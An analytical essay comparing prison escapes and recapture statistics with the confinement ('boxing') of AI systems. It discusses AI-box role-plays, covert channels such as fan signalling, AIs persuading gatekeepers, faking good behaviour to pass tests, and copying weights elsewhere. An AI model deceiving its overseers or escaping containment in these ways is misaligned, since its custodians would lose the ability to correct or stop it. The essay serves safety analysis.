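# Prison escapes and the confinement of an AI whose escape could not be undone

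## What does the comparison between prisons and a confined AI claim?

Boxing, also called containment or confinement, means keeping an AI on a restricted computer system with few, supervised channels to the outside world. A boxed AI might run on a machine with no network connection, control no equipment, and exchange typed messages with one person. Boxing is meant to let people study an AI before trusting it. Studying a sufficiently capable AI may itself be dangerous, since the AI might tamper with its tests, copy itself to the internet, or persuade its developers to do something harmful.

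Prisons confine people imperfectly. Some staff become corrupt every year, contraband gets in, and a few prisoners escape, but societies still use prisons. Since at least 2010, people arguing about AI have cited that record as a reason to think that confining an AI, or "boxing" it, can work. Their opponents reply that the record is a poor guide because nobody could recapture an escaped AI.

### Boxes and gatekeepers

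Two role-plays in 2002 shaped much of the debate about boxing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, thought that securing the hardware made no difference, because an AI more intelligent than any human would make its guard want to release it. He wanted to answer people who thought that sealed hardware would hold even such an AI, since the guard could always refuse. He played the AI in a private text chat, and his opponent played the gatekeeper, a person who talks to a boxed AI and has the power to release it. Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March and David McFadzean in July. Yudkowsky agreed to pay Russell $10, and later McFadzean $20, for keeping the AI in the box.

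Under the rules that Yudkowsky wrote down after the July game, the gatekeeper must keep talking for a minimum time the players set beforehand (two hours in both of the 2002 games) and may resist by any means, including flat refusal. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI and may not consult friends. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper lets the AI go voluntarily, so trickery does not count, and neither does a careless gatekeeper giving the AI an internet connection that a real AI could use to escape. Yudkowsky remarked that where security was lax, a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor with a phone, but he set that case aside as a different question. The games therefore test only how one mind can influence another through text, without the colleagues, locks and procedures that would surround the conversation in a prison.

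Yudkowsky described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". He and another player, Justin Corwin, won many of their games but not all, according to *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an entry by Bloom and Multicore on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing AI safety.

Academic writers took up the subject some years later. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that developers should create the first AIs at or above human level inside simulated worlds, from which nothing could leak out, while people observed from outside. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Roman Yampolskiy (2011) formalised this proposal as an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem", examined the existing solutions and their shortcomings, and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. He hoped only that the protocol might delay the harm from superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best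 human minds, while people drew some benefit from it.

Bloom and Multicore take a list of measures from two papers, Yampolskiy's and *Thinking inside the box*. Developers can deny the AI control of machinery, limit what it reads and writes, reset its memory at intervals, encrypt parts of its program, or place it in a virtual world where they could spot bad intentions early. They can also build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, although letting a person read its answers carries some risk. These measures can still leave covert channels, which Yampolskiy's later essay *The AI containment problem* describes as paths for information that the designers of a box did not anticipate. For example, an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan could use the fan to send signals in Morse code.

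### Two exchanges about prisons

In August 2010 a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early debate took place, disputed the claim that nobody could restrain a superintelligent machine. The commenter wrote that people restrain intelligent agents in prisons all the time, and usually succeed, although the prisoners may be cleverer than the guards and often outnumber them. From this the commenter concluded that several dull agents can hold one clever one, that a cage with no intelligence can do the same, and that the guards can be machines. The commenter added that engineers can test a large system in pieces, at small scale, or in a virtual environment where failure does less harm.

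One commenter granted that prisons usually hold captives of human intelligence, but asked how effective the very first prison had been, since that was the equivalent case. The objection has some force, because prison staff can draw on what earlier custodians learned from escapes, and the first people to hold a superhuman AI would have no such lessons. The counterargument was that the box would be nothing like a first prison, because anyone able to build a powerful intelligence could also build powerful guards, and programmers isolate the programs they test with software (a test harness), not with people. If that is right, the 2002 role-plays are weak evidence, because they used a single human as the guard. Elsewhere on the forum, a commenter argued more generally that greater intelligence would help jailers and captives equally, leaving the balance between them unchanged. That holds only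 if the guards improve as early as the captive does, and if the people in charge have some reason to trust guards as intelligent as the captive.

Another participant in the 2010 exchange saw some merit in the worry about a sudden breakout, but thought a different argument was much stronger. On that argument, an AI would have an incentive to behave as its developers expected and pass every test until they no longer controlled it. The prison equivalent is an inmate who behaves well in order to be paroled.

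Players of the role-playing game Eclipse Phase had a similar discussion in *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread on the game's forum. Byzantine Laser brought up Yudkowsky's role-plays, and a poster called Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's counterexample that many real prisoners presumably argue for their release, yet very few get free that way. Arenamontanus's explanation was that a prisoner has to convince a system, which can punish disloyal jailers and check their decisions. Byzantine Laser added that a cell-block guard who wants to help a prisoner must still get him past a guard at the front door, who probably cares much less about that prisoner. The cell-block guard can foresee this, and so is less likely to try. The equivalent for an AI would be to give control of its links to the outside world to people who have little or no contact with the AI.

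This is the best version of the comparison because it identifies something the role-plays left out and explains why it should help. Arenamontanus also saw a weakness in it. A guard can free an AI without opening a gate, by running a program the AI supplied, following advice that looks innocuous, or building something to its design. A guard watching the door for a prisoner may not recognise any of these as an escape.

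The second LessWrong exchange, in early 2015, began with a parable in which a gatekeeper examines a confined Intelligence for many years and never thinks it should go free, and humankind lives in peace. The Intelligence then turns out to be a human prisoner and the gatekeeper a parole board. The author asked why confinement should be so much harder when the captive is artificial, given that a parole board is sometimes right to let a person go. Someone replied that an AI can fake sanity better than a board can detect insanity, that it could do much more damage to society, and that nobody can arrest it again once it is free.

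The author reasonably replied that societies accept deadly risks for the sake of what they gain. People on parole do kill, cars kill many people every year, and nuclear power stations operate near towns. Societies would be tempted to accept the risks of a useful AI for the same reason. But the author also conceded that parolees do not threaten the whole species. Another commenter saw this as the difference, since people in this debate presume that an unboxed AI would threaten it.

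### Breaches, escapes and failures that last

These exchanges run together events that differ in what a custodian can do about them afterwards. The table separates them, with invented examples.

| Term | Meaning | In a prison | With an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | Any failure of a custodial rule or barrier | An officer brings in a phone for a prisoner | A technician connects a networked laptop to the isolated machine |
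| Escape | The captive gets beyond its custodian's control | A prisoner walks out in a visitor's clothes | A copy of the AI runs on rented computers that its developer cannot switch off |
| Outside action | The captive affects people or systems it was not allowed to reach, while still in custody | A prisoner orders an assault by phone from his cell | An AI under test breaks into another company's server, while its developer can still switch it off |
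| Recapture | The return of an escaped captive to custody | Police find the prisoner at a relative's house and bring him back | Investigators find and stop every copy, running or stored |
| Irreversible failure | A failure after which no later action restores the earlier state or choices | An escaped prisoner kills a witness | An escaped AI helps someone to release a lethal virus that then spreads |

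Most breaches are not escapes. A prisoner with a smuggled phone has broken a rule, and the phone may lead to something worse, but he is still in his cell. An escape can be reversed if police catch the prisoner before he does lasting harm. Irreversible failures can also happen without an escape. An assault ordered by phone may kill its victim, and an AI could do permanent damage through actions that affect the outside world while its developer could still switch it off.

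The two cases differ most in recapture, because an AI can be copied. A trained model consists of stored numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. Unlike a prisoner, who is in one place, an AI can run in several places at once and be stored in others. Stopping one copy therefore doesn't affect any copies that investigators haven't found.

An exposure is one occasion when custody could fail, such as a prisoner's journey to hospital or a conversation between an AI and its gatekeeper. The failure probability, *p*, is the chance that one exposure ends in an escape.

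### The argument in steps

With those terms in place, the argument behind the 2015 reply can take the form of three premises and a conclusion:

1. Prisons suffer steady breaches.
2. Prisons remain adequate because custodians usually recapture escapees and because the harm that escapees do is bounded.
3. Nobody could recapture an escaped AI, or the harm it did would have no bound.
4. So a breach rate that is tolerable in a prison is not tolerable for an AI.

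To reach its conclusion, the argument relies on the principle that the worse a failure is and the harder it is to repair, the less often a custodian can tolerate it. Few people would dispute this principle, so the disagreements are about the premises.

Premise 2 depends on the word "because". It is a claim about repair, whereas the commenter of 2010 was reassured by a claim about prevention, that prisons usually hold their captives. If prisons survive mainly because walls and guards stop nearly everyone, some of their record might apply to a box. If they survive mainly because police bring escapees back, much of that record applies only as far as someone could hunt down an AI. A prison system that had a hundred escapes a year might be tolerable if it recovered everyone within days, but it would be a scandal if it recovered no one.

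Premise 3 offers two alternatives, and they need separate support. An AI that was easy to find could still do enormous harm in the week before anyone stopped it, while one that was impossible to find might do very little, like a fugitive who takes a job under another name and never troubles anyone again. So an AI that can't be recaptured is alarming only if it would be both able and disposed to cause harm. One player in the Eclipse Phase thread thought a superintelligence was enormously unlikely to be malicious. Arenamontanus answered that the danger was neglect rather than malice, because an AI pursuing some goal of its own could trample on things people care deeply about if its goal left no room for them. That danger doesn't require a hostile AI, but it does require that developers fail to give the AI goals that suit people.

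The conclusion, step 4, concerns the rate of breaches, while premise 3 concerns escapes. How easily breaches lead to an escape depends on the custodian's security arrangements. If a single gatekeeper holds the only key, corrupting that person is enough for an escape. A custodian can tolerate many breaches if an escape requires several people who never meet the captive to each make a mistake. The argument therefore rules out copying both a prison's breach rate and its layers of security, but it doesn't require preventing every breach, such as a smuggled phone.

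Some writers draw a stronger conclusion, that no form of custody is adequate for a sufficiently capable AI. Bloom and Multicore describe long-term boxing of an AGI, an AI with general abilities at or beyond the human level, as unlikely to succeed, because the AI might persuade someone to free it. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* presents an argument from the theory of computation that total containment is impossible in principle. The four steps above do not lead so far. They establish that an AI's custodian has to meet a stricter standard than a prison governor, and a strict standard may still be one that somebody can meet. To get to the stronger conclusion, its supporters must add a further premise:

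5. Every feasible form of custody would, over the time it had to last, carry a greater chance of escape than anyone could tolerate.

Premise 5 is a claim about captives and guards, so it needs evidence about them. Showing how terrible an escape would be cannot establish it, except in the extreme case where the tolerable chance of escape is zero. One LessWrong commenter argued against the premise on the grounds that even a powerful AI must do some minimum amount of computation to model its guards' security arrangements, and perhaps their psychology, before it can deceive them. If the custodians raise that minimum to 2^20 times (about a million times) the computation the AI can do between audits, then on this reasoning the AI has about one chance in a million of learning to deceive before an auditor notices. The figure depends on how well the custodians know the minimum, and it assumes that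 an auditor would recognise the AI's preparations on seeing them.

The words "over the time it had to last" also matter, because a box that would probably fail within thirty years may be good enough for six months. So Yampolskiy does not contradict himself when he thinks long-term, secure confinement is unlikely but recommends a confinement protocol, in the hope that it will give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

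Arenamontanus proposed a more cautious version of premise 5, that perhaps nobody can prove any security measure sound against a superintelligence. Its custodians would then never know whether they were being paranoid, being prudent or wasting their effort. If this version replaces premise 5, the stronger conclusion becomes that nobody would be in a position to rely on a box, rather than that every box will fail.

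## How often do prisons fail, and why do they survive it?

Counting can partly settle whether prisons survive by preventing escapes or by reversing them. His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS, 2026) recorded 14 escapes in England and Wales in the year to March 2026. The number of prisoners averaged about 87,300 (calculated from HMPPS's rates per 1,000 prisoners), so there was one escape for roughly every 6,200 prisoners.

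All 14 prisoners got away from escorts, the staff who guard prisoners on journeys to places such as courts and hospitals. Private contractors were guarding 11 of them, and HMPPS's own staff were guarding the other three. Nobody broke out of a prison, and the number who do so each year has not exceeded four since the year ending in March 2005. None of the 14 was a Category A prisoner, one whose escape officials consider highly dangerous.

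### Four ways out of custody

The Ministry of Justice's *Guide to HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026) defines "escape" narrowly. A prisoner has escaped if he gets through the perimeter of a closed prison or out of the control of an escort, and then either stays free for at least 15 minutes or commits an offence before anyone recaptures him. Tricking staff into an early release, for example by impersonating another prisoner, also counts. A prisoner who breaks away from his escort and is recaptured ten minutes later usually doesn't appear in the total. Allowing 15 minutes is reasonable for a man on foot, but it would be a poor rule for an AI that could copy itself elsewhere in that time.

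Prisoners can get beyond the service's control in three other ways. They abscond if they leave open conditions, where no wall, lock or direct supervision holds them. Prisoners on temporary licence, perhaps to find work or see their families, fail to return if they are not back by midnight on the day they are due. A release in error happens when staff free a prisoner through a mistake that nobody engineered, such as misplacing a warrant or miscalculating a sentence.

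| Way out of custody, year to March 2026 | Number | Per 1,000 prisoners | Still free after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 14 | 0.16 | 4 (29%) |
| Abscond | 78 | 0.9 | 30 (38%) |
| Failure to return from temporary release | 51 | 0.6 | 12 (24%) |
| Release in error | 192 | 2.2 | no figure |

Altogether, prisoners in England and Wales were out of custody when they should have been in it on 335 occasions, or about one for every 260 prisoners. The prisoner had overcome a barrier, evaded a guard or tricked the staff on only 14 of those occasions. More than half were the custodian's mistakes. Yudkowsky's rules for the 2002 role-plays excluded such mistakes.

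The figure of 192 is probably too low as well. HMPPS counts 312 releases in error for the previous year, of which staff recorded 258 before the reporting period closed and 54 afterwards. Dame Lynne Owens, who led an independent review of these releases, found that officials had only a limited understanding of the risk the releases posed.

Prison managers also take some risks on purpose. They let prisoners out on temporary licence 404,005 times during the year, and prisoners broke a licence condition 925 times, or about once in every 440 releases. In 275 of these cases the prisoner came back late but before midnight, in 51 the prisoner did not come back that day, and in 20 HMPPS recorded an offence as the main failure. The rest include drinking and gambling. HMPPS accepts these failures because temporary release helps prisoners resettle, and a large 2018 Ministry of Justice study linked it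 to a small reduction in reoffending.

An overall rate per prisoner obscures large differences between settings. Contractors made 589,420 escort journeys, with about one escape for every 54,000. In open prisons, HMPPS recorded an annual rate of 112 absconds per 1,000 prisoners whose main offence was theft, or about one for every nine, even though these prisoners knew the police would look for them.

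Breaches short of escape are much more common. Staff found mobile phones in 11,916 incidents, or one for every seven prisoners, and drugs in 26,630. They also saw drones on 1,497 occasions. There were 76,740 finds of forbidden items of any kind, nearly nine for every ten prisoners. These numbers depend partly on how hard staff look, so a rise may mean better searching. Still, there were about 850 phone finds for each escape, so a prison can evidently keep its prisoners even when contraband gets in all year.

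### Staff who break the rules

Some of the people guarding the prisoners also fail every year. HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) dismissed 405 prison and probation staff in the year to March 2025, according to *More prison staff appear in court as 1,000 staff have been disciplined* in Inside Time, a newspaper for prisoners. That figure is consistent with HMPPS's own *HM Prison and Probation Service annual staff equalities report* (2025), which gives 1,344 conduct and discipline cases, 30.1% of which ended in dismissal. The service employed 68,911 people at the end of that year, so it dismissed about one in 170.

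Dismissals rose by about two-fifths from 287 the previous year. HMPPS suggests that conduct cases may have increased because staff have become more confident about speaking out and managers have clearer instructions for handling reports.

Misconduct is a much wider category than corruption. Alongside the figures, Inside Time reported the court case of a former officer at Manchester prison who had attempted to abuse children online, a grave crime that gave no prisoner a way round the rules. It also reported the case of an officer at Lowdham Grange prison who admitted to a flirtatious relationship with an inmate, which is much closer to what a captive might exploit. A count of dismissals includes both kinds of case, along with lesser offences.

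The figure is also hard to compare with the escapes. About a third of the workforce are in probation grades, supervising offenders in the community. During the year, 3.2 in every 100 prison officers faced conduct and discipline action, compared with 1.9 in the workforce as a whole. The figure excludes employees of private prisons and escort contractors, although contractors were in charge on 11 of the 14 occasions in 2025–26 when a prisoner escaped. Some of the 405 may also have won their jobs back on appeal.

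More recent figures cover only prison officers. Of the 2,095 who left in the year to June 2026, 23.0% (about 480) were dismissed, according to HMPPS's *HM Prison and Probation Service workforce quarterly* (2026). This figure includes dismissals for any reason.

Despite these problems, few prisoners get out. The service recorded 12 escapes in the year it dismissed 405 staff. The front-door argument from the Eclipse Phase thread could explain this pattern, because one corrupt officer can carry a phone in but usually needs other people's help, or their inattention, to get a prisoner out. The totals don't prove this explanation, since they don't show whether any of the 405 tried to free anyone.

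### How many come back

Recapture is less reliable than people usually assume when they cite it in defence of prisons. In the figures for England and Wales, 46 of 143 prisoners, or nearly a third, were still free after 30 days. These were 4 of the 14 who escaped, 30 of the 78 who absconded and 12 of the 51 who failed to return from temporary release.

American research has found a much higher rate of recapture. In *Catch 'em if you can*, Peterson (2024) used a systematic search of open sources to study 610 people who had escaped from prisons or from jails, which are local facilities for people awaiting trial or serving short sentences. More than 91% were back in custody within a year, and very few stayed free for more than a few days. In an interview for Scripps News's *How common are prison escapes in the US*, Peterson put the rate in his own and other people's research at "well above 90%,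 probably pretty close to 100%".

Much of the difference comes from the counting methods. Peterson's rate includes recaptures within a year, while the British rate includes only those within a month. The 15-minute rule also excludes the quickest recaptures from the British total. If the total included, say, another 14 prisoners who broke away from their escorts and were recaptured within 15 minutes, the proportion of escapees still free after a month would fall from 29% to 14%, without the police catching anyone faster. HMPPS also warns that prisons sometimes report recapture dates late, so it may have to revise the figures.

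In England and Wales, absconders outnumber escapees by more than five to one. Peterson found that people who left non-secure facilities, whom Americans call walkaways, were less likely to be recaptured than people who escaped from secure ones, and stayed free for longer. Police may put less effort into finding a thief who left an open prison than a man who fought his way out of a van, but Peterson's regressions cannot show whether this is the reason.

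With so few escapes, chance also affects the rate. In the previous year, 2 of the 12 escapees were free after 30 days. If the 14 escapes are treated as a random sample, 4 out of 14 is statistically compatible with an underlying rate anywhere between about 8% and 58%. The figure for absconders is more reliable because it is based on more cases, but it also changed in a single year, from 26% to 38%.

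Samples drawn from news reports have a different weakness, because journalists cover some escapes and ignore others. CBS News collected data from 26 American states and found more than 1,100 escapes from custody over five years, many of them unlike the escapes of violent criminals that become national news. Press-based samples therefore probably contain too many dramatic cases.

A sample drawn from press reports could overstate or understate the recapture rate, and it is hard to predict which. Publicity helps the police because more people know whom to look for. Scripps News describes a 2005 study which found that an escapee's risk of capture was seven times as great after he had featured on the television programme *America's Most Wanted*. If the escapees in the news are easier to catch, partly because of the publicity, the sample will overstate recapture. But reporters may never hear of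 a prisoner whom officers caught in the car park, and a researcher may find no report of a capture that did take place. Both problems would make the rate look too low.

The HMPPS figures are better evidence of how many people are still free after a month, because they don't depend on news coverage. Peterson's study is more useful for showing how the type of custody affects recapture. Both support the claim that custodians recover most of the people they lose, but not that they recover everyone or do so before an escapee has time to do harm.

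### What escapees do while they are free

American courts have sometimes given longer sentences for escape on the "powder keg" theory, which holds that every escape is inherently violent. Peterson and Mellow (2024), in *How often and under what circumstances do escapes from prison and jail*, tested the theory on open-source data on 610 escapees. They found violence in 19.2% of incidents: during the breakout in 10.9%, in the community in 8.4% and during recapture in 5.7%. These figures overlap because some incidents turned violent at more than one stage.

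So the theory is wrong about four escapes out of five. Violence was more likely when prisoners escaped from secure custody or while outside the facility, when they fled in the morning or evening, and when they came from a jail rather than a lower-security prison. Peterson and Mellow warn that their sample does not represent all American escapes and, because it comes from open sources, may well exaggerate how common violence is.

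The 8.4% figure, about one incident in twelve, matters most to the public because it covers what happens between the breakout and the recapture. A society can live with a rate that low, though it is too high to call escapes harmless. The figure also counts incidents regardless of severity, so an escape in which someone was punched counts the same as one in which someone was killed.

Escapees do not seem to be less dangerous than other prisoners. The United States Sentencing Commission (2023) followed federal offenders released in 2010 and found that the median time to rearrest was ten months for those sentenced for escape and 19 months for the others. The Correctional Service of Canada reported in *Escapes from Federal Custody* that 60% of the offenders in the escapes it reviewed were serving time for a serious violent offence. If escapees are as dangerous as other prisoners, the limited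 harm they do is probably due more to their circumstances, including how briefly most of them are free, than to their character.

### What keeps the harm small

Prison staff normally discover quickly that someone has gone, because they count prisoners at set times of day and a missing prisoner leaves an empty cell. If a prisoner on temporary release has not returned by midnight, the prison notifies the police and activates its contingency plans.

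Such a check is missing when staff free a prisoner by mistake, because the prison's records show that he should be gone. Some of these mistakes are discovered only after HMPPS has closed its annual count, more than two months after the year ends. A headcount works only if the list of who should be there is right and the captive cannot be in two places. An AI's custodian could find the original still running in its box without knowing whether a copy had left.

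A fugitive has one body, which needs food and somewhere to sleep, and which other people can recognise. He has to buy what he needs, steal it, or trust somebody who might turn him in. Good Morning America's *Jailers face mounting questions after string of suspected murderers escape* describes how a man named Abril escaped from a hospital in Roseville, a suburb of Sacramento, where officers were supposed to be watching him around the clock. A deputy chased him on foot and lost him, but officers caught him after somebody spotted him in a residential area about six miles away. Nobody reported any injuries.

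The deputy's failure mattered less because other people were also looking. Police officers outnumber any fugitive many thousands to one, and they can ask the public to help. Danelo Cavalcante, a convicted murderer, escaped from a Pennsylvania jail and stayed free in the Philadelphia suburbs for two weeks, according to CBS News, despite a search that made national headlines. Scripps News adds that he was reportedly armed. He was dangerous throughout those two weeks, but only to people near him, and the danger ended when the police caught him. He could not make copies of himself or become much more powerful while they searched.

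Anyone who thinks of helping a prisoner has to consider the risk of punishment. The American federal sentencing guideline for escape also covers people who instigate one. The United States Sentencing Commission found that judges sent 99.2% of the people they sentenced for escape offences to prison, for an average of 12 months. In England, the officer at Lowdham Grange received a suspended prison sentence for a relationship with an inmate, although no escape took place. These threats deter officers because they have jobs, families and addresses, and will still be living in the same country after the prisoner has gone. The threats would apply equally to the human guards of an AI, if the guards expected the courts to be working normally after an escape.

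Many escapes also cut custody short by only a limited time, because the prisoner was going to be released anyway. The Correctional Service of Canada counted between 5 and 16 escapes from federal custody in each fiscal year from 2018–19 to 2023–24. Among the escapees it reviewed, 84% were serving sentences of fixed length, and 62% of those were within a year of the date on which the law would normally require their release. Such a prisoner may be dangerous during the months he gains, but society had already accepted that he would soon be free. This is not true of an AI whose developers confined it because they did not know whether it would ever be safe to release.

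### Learning from failure

People from outside the prison immediately investigate every escape in England and Wales. According to the Ministry of Justice, the aim is to find out what went wrong and learn from it. After the escapee is recaptured, prosecutors normally charge him, and the prison service usually reviews his security category and may move him somewhere more secure. The prison service thus recovers the prisoner and gets an account of how he escaped.

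Prison officials have been able to adjust how much risk they take with temporary release because no single failure prevented them from trying again. Between 2013 and 2015, they tightened the rules, and the annual number of releases fell from 530,886 to 320,582. In 2019, the ministry allowed governors to use temporary release earlier and more often. More than 99% of releases still happen without a failure.

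Absconds have become much rarer over a longer period. HMPPS recorded 1,301 in the year to March 2004 and 57 in the year to March 2025, before the rise to 78. Lessons from earlier absconds may not explain the whole fall, since a change in the number or type of prisoners in open conditions could also have reduced the number. But a prison service with hundreds of absconds a year has plenty of cases from which to work out who is likely to leave and when. The first prison had no such cases, and one commenter in 2010 thought it was the proper comparison for an AI's box.

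### Prevention that depends on recapture

If the police in England and Wales stopped recapturing anyone, and prisoners and staff kept behaving as they do now, the prisons would lose about 335 people a year, or fewer than four in every thousand. They would still hold nearly everyone, which supports the commenter of 2010, who was impressed by how rarely prisoners get out at all.

But prisoners would behave differently if they could not be recaptured. No wall holds people in open prisons or on temporary licence, so the likelihood of recapture, prosecution and a move to a stricter prison must be a large part of why they don't abscond. Without the prospect of recapture, the other penalties would not deter them, and many more would presumably leave. The prison service would then have to give up open prisons and temporary release and rely on walls. The low rate of loss in these looser forms of custody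 is therefore partly a product of recapture, and is not separate evidence that prevention works.

Closed prisons depend on recapture much less than open ones do, because they hold people mainly through barriers and supervision. Nobody broke out of one in the year to March 2026, although thousands of forbidden phones got in and some staff were corrupt. The claim that prisons are adequate because the police bring escapees back is therefore too strong for closed prisons. Their record is the most relevant prison evidence for a captive that nobody could recapture, but it comes from holding prisoners who knew that the police would hunt for them if they escaped and would probably find them.

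## Which prison escapes could not be repaired?

Most fugitives do limited harm, partly because the police find them soon. They never found George Blake, a Soviet spy who escaped from Wormwood Scrubs prison in London in October 1966. He lived in Russia until he died in 2020, aged 98.

### George Blake

Blake was an officer in MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. North Korean soldiers captured him in 1950, and after his return he worked for both MI6 and Soviet intelligence. According to the Foreign Office Historians' *What's the Context?* (2016), he betrayed many agents who were later executed, and told the Soviet authorities about an Anglo-American listening tunnel under Berlin. A Polish defector's information led to his arrest, and in May 1961 a judge sentenced him to 42 years in prison.

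The prison service put Blake in an ordinary wing for long-term prisoners. Five months later it took him off the list of likely escapers, but an officer still had to listen to his conversations with visitors. He was a model prisoner and helped with literacy classes. The deputy governor did not trust him and wrote that he "must always be under the closest supervision".

On the evening of 22 October 1966, Blake climbed through a landing window with a broken bar and went over the outer wall on a home-made ladder of nylon and knitting needles. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, records the Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins, saying that the wing had its full complement of staff that evening, so the prison's shortage of officers doesn't explain the escape.

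The escape was "entirely an amateur affair", as History News Network puts it, though many people assumed that the KGB had organised it. Time reported that detectives were watching disused airfields, the docks and the Soviet and East European embassies. Sean Bourke, who had received a seven-year sentence for sending a policeman a bomb in a biscuit tin, helped Blake over the wall and hid him. Michael Randle and Pat Pottle, two anti-nuclear campaigners who had met Blake in prison, arranged the rest. Just before Christmas, Randle drove his wife and children across the Channel in a campervan, with Blake under the back seats, and delivered him to an East German border checkpoint. Blake's KGB controller then arranged his journey to Moscow.

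A fugitive usually has to rely on people who might turn him in, and the threat of prison deters most people from helping him. Neither protected the public here, because Randle and Pottle saw Blake as a fellow political prisoner and were willing to take the risk. The police had about two months to catch him before he came under the protection of a state that regarded him as a hero.

### What recapture would have undone

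One MP told the Commons that Blake's escape was the worst ever in terms of importance, because he had sent an unknown number of British agents to their deaths. Blake had betrayed those agents before his arrest, so his escape did not cause their deaths and recapturing him could not have reversed them.

If the police had caught Blake while he was still hiding in England, he would have gone back to prison with 37 years of his sentence left, and nearly all the damage from his escape would have been repaired. Once he reached Moscow, he could tell the KGB anything he had learned since his arrest, such as what his interrogators had wanted to know, and no later arrest could have undone that. This information was probably worth much less than what he had already given away, because he had been out of MI6 for more than five years.

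Blake is therefore a good example of a captive whom nobody could recapture, but not of one who did unlimited harm after escaping, which is the other alternative in premise 3.

Other prisoners could do more damage by escaping. An escaped terrorist might carry out an attack before the police found him, or train other people to carry out more. Recapturing him would not bring back the dead or disband the group. The harm an escape can do depends heavily on who escapes, and after 1966 the British government began to sort its prisoners by how much harm their escape could do.

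### Mountbatten and Category A

Two days after Blake's escape, Jenkins asked Lord Mountbatten, an admiral, to lead an inquiry into prison security. Mountbatten reported within two months and made 52 recommendations. He concluded that Wormwood Scrubs had little chance of holding Blake once he decided to escape, and that the country had no really secure prison.

In a debate on the report in Hansard (1967), Jenkins said that 86 prisoners had escaped from closed prisons in 1966, down from 114 in 1961. He was worried that poor security had persisted for so long. If prisons lose dozens of people every year, he argued, some of them will inevitably be important to the state or a real menace to the public. An escape rate may be tolerable for burglars, but at that rate someone like Blake will eventually get out unless the prison service holds such prisoners differently.

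The service now sorts men into four categories. Those in Category D can live in open prisons, those in Category C are unlikely to try to escape, and for those in Category B escape must be very difficult. Category A is for prisoners whose escape would put the public, the police or national security in great danger, and for them "the aim must be to make escape impossible". That wording comes from HMPPS's *The Identification, Initial Categorisation and Management of Potential and Provisional Category A* (2015), instructions that the service re-issued in August 2026. Prisons must report everyone charged with a terrorist offence or under the Official Secrets Act to a central team, which decides whether to treat them as Category A.

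Officials normally choose Category A prisoners by how dangerous they would be after escaping, however unlikely they are to escape. *Written evidence from a serving prisoner, HMP Wakefield*, submitted to Parliament, objects to this. It argues that the category should exclude people who are physically incapable of escaping, and that a smaller high-security system would save a great deal of money. The argument is reasonable if staff can reliably tell who is incapable, but according to the instructions, nobody can foresee all the circumstances in which an escape may occur.

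Once a prisoner is in Category A, officials do consider how likely he is to escape, and they class his escape risk as standard, high or exceptional. High risk can mean that he has money, a position in organised crime or associates who might help him. Exceptional risk means that there is credible intelligence of a plan. The prison service introduced these classes after two Category A prisoners escaped from Gartree prison by helicopter in 1987, according to Nethercott's thesis on high-risk prisoners. At the end of 1992, 79 of the 558 Category A prisoners were high risk and 22 were exceptional risk (Hansard, 1993).

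British prisons work to two standards. Officials try to prevent every escape by a few prisoners, but for most they accept some escapes and absconds in return for cheaper custody and better preparation for release. Mountbatten supported both standards, and he thought it reasonable to take certain risks in choosing who went to open prisons.

Jenkins insisted that the service use Category A "very sparingly", or it would lose its meaning. Some "pretty ugly characters" would have to go into Category B to leave room for worse ones. In June 1971 Category A held 263 people, less than 1% of all prisoners, according to Hansard (1971). It now holds roughly 1,000, still about 1%.

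The strict standard is hard on the people subject to it. The Prison Reform Trust's *Understanding and improving the Category A review process* (2026) describes remote prisons, vetting that limits family visits, and constant monitoring. To leave Category A, a prisoner must provide convincing evidence that he would now be much less likely to reoffend if he got out. Officials usually decide this from a dossier of about 20 pages, whereas a parole dossier for the same man would probably have at least 300. Some long-sentence prisoners the Trust consulted believed that the prison service was keeping them in high security longer than necessary. A custodian determined never to release the wrong person will sometimes hold people who are no longer dangerous, and has no easy way to tell which people those are.

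### Two escapes in 29 years

HMPPS counts two escapes by Category A prisoners in the last 29 years, one in the year to March 2012 and the other in the year to March 2013. The total includes escapes from both prisons and escorts. Calculating a rate requires the number of Category A prisoners, which the government does not publish regularly.

An average of 1,000 Category A prisoners is a fair working assumption. Ministers told Parliament there were 889 in February 2000 (Hansard, 2000) and gave figures that add up to at least 944 for January 2001 (Hansard, 2001). More recently, a prisoner at Frankland told the Prison Reform Trust that officials had to process over 1,000 Category A reports a year. Parallel Parliament's *Prison Accommodation* (2023) gives a much larger figure of 5,039, but this covers everyone in the prisons that can hold Category A men, and most of those prisoners are in lower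 categories. At Frankland, for example, only 258 of 821 prisoners were Category A.

A prisoner-year is one prisoner held for one year. With 1,000 prisoners over 29 years, the service held Category A prisoners for about 29,000 prisoner-years and lost two of them, or one for every 14,500 prisoner-years. If *p* is the chance that a prisoner escapes in a given year, and each year's chance is independent of the others, the chance of at least one escape in *n* prisoner-years is

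1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 2/29,000, a service holding 1,000 such prisoners (*n* = 1,000) would have about a 6.7% chance of losing at least one in any given year.

This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only two events. If the true rate were twice as high, the service would still have had two escapes or fewer in about a quarter of 29-year periods. If the true rate were half as high, it would have had two or more about equally often. The table gives the range of rates compatible with two escapes, as a 95% confidence interval.

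| | Escapes per prisoner-year | Chance of at least one in 1,000 prisoner-years |
|---|---|---|
| Low end | 1 in 120,000 | 0.8% |
| Best estimate | 1 in 14,500 | 6.7% |
| High end | 1 in 4,000 | 22% |

The assumption about the population matters much less. An average of 800 prisoners would raise the best estimate in the last column to 8.3%, and an average of 1,200 would lower it to 5.6%.

These numbers are weak evidence even that the strict standard achieves a lower escape rate than the ordinary one. Category A prisoners escaped at a rate of about 0.07 per 1,000 a year, compared with 0.16 for all prisoners in the year to March 2026. At the higher rate, between four and five Category A escapes would be expected in 29 years, and there would be about a 16% chance of two or fewer. The comparison is also rough, because it sets one recent year against three decades. But it probably understates what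 the strict standard achieves. Some Category A prisoners have money, violent associates and many years left to serve, so as a group they would presumably escape more often than other prisoners if held in the same way.

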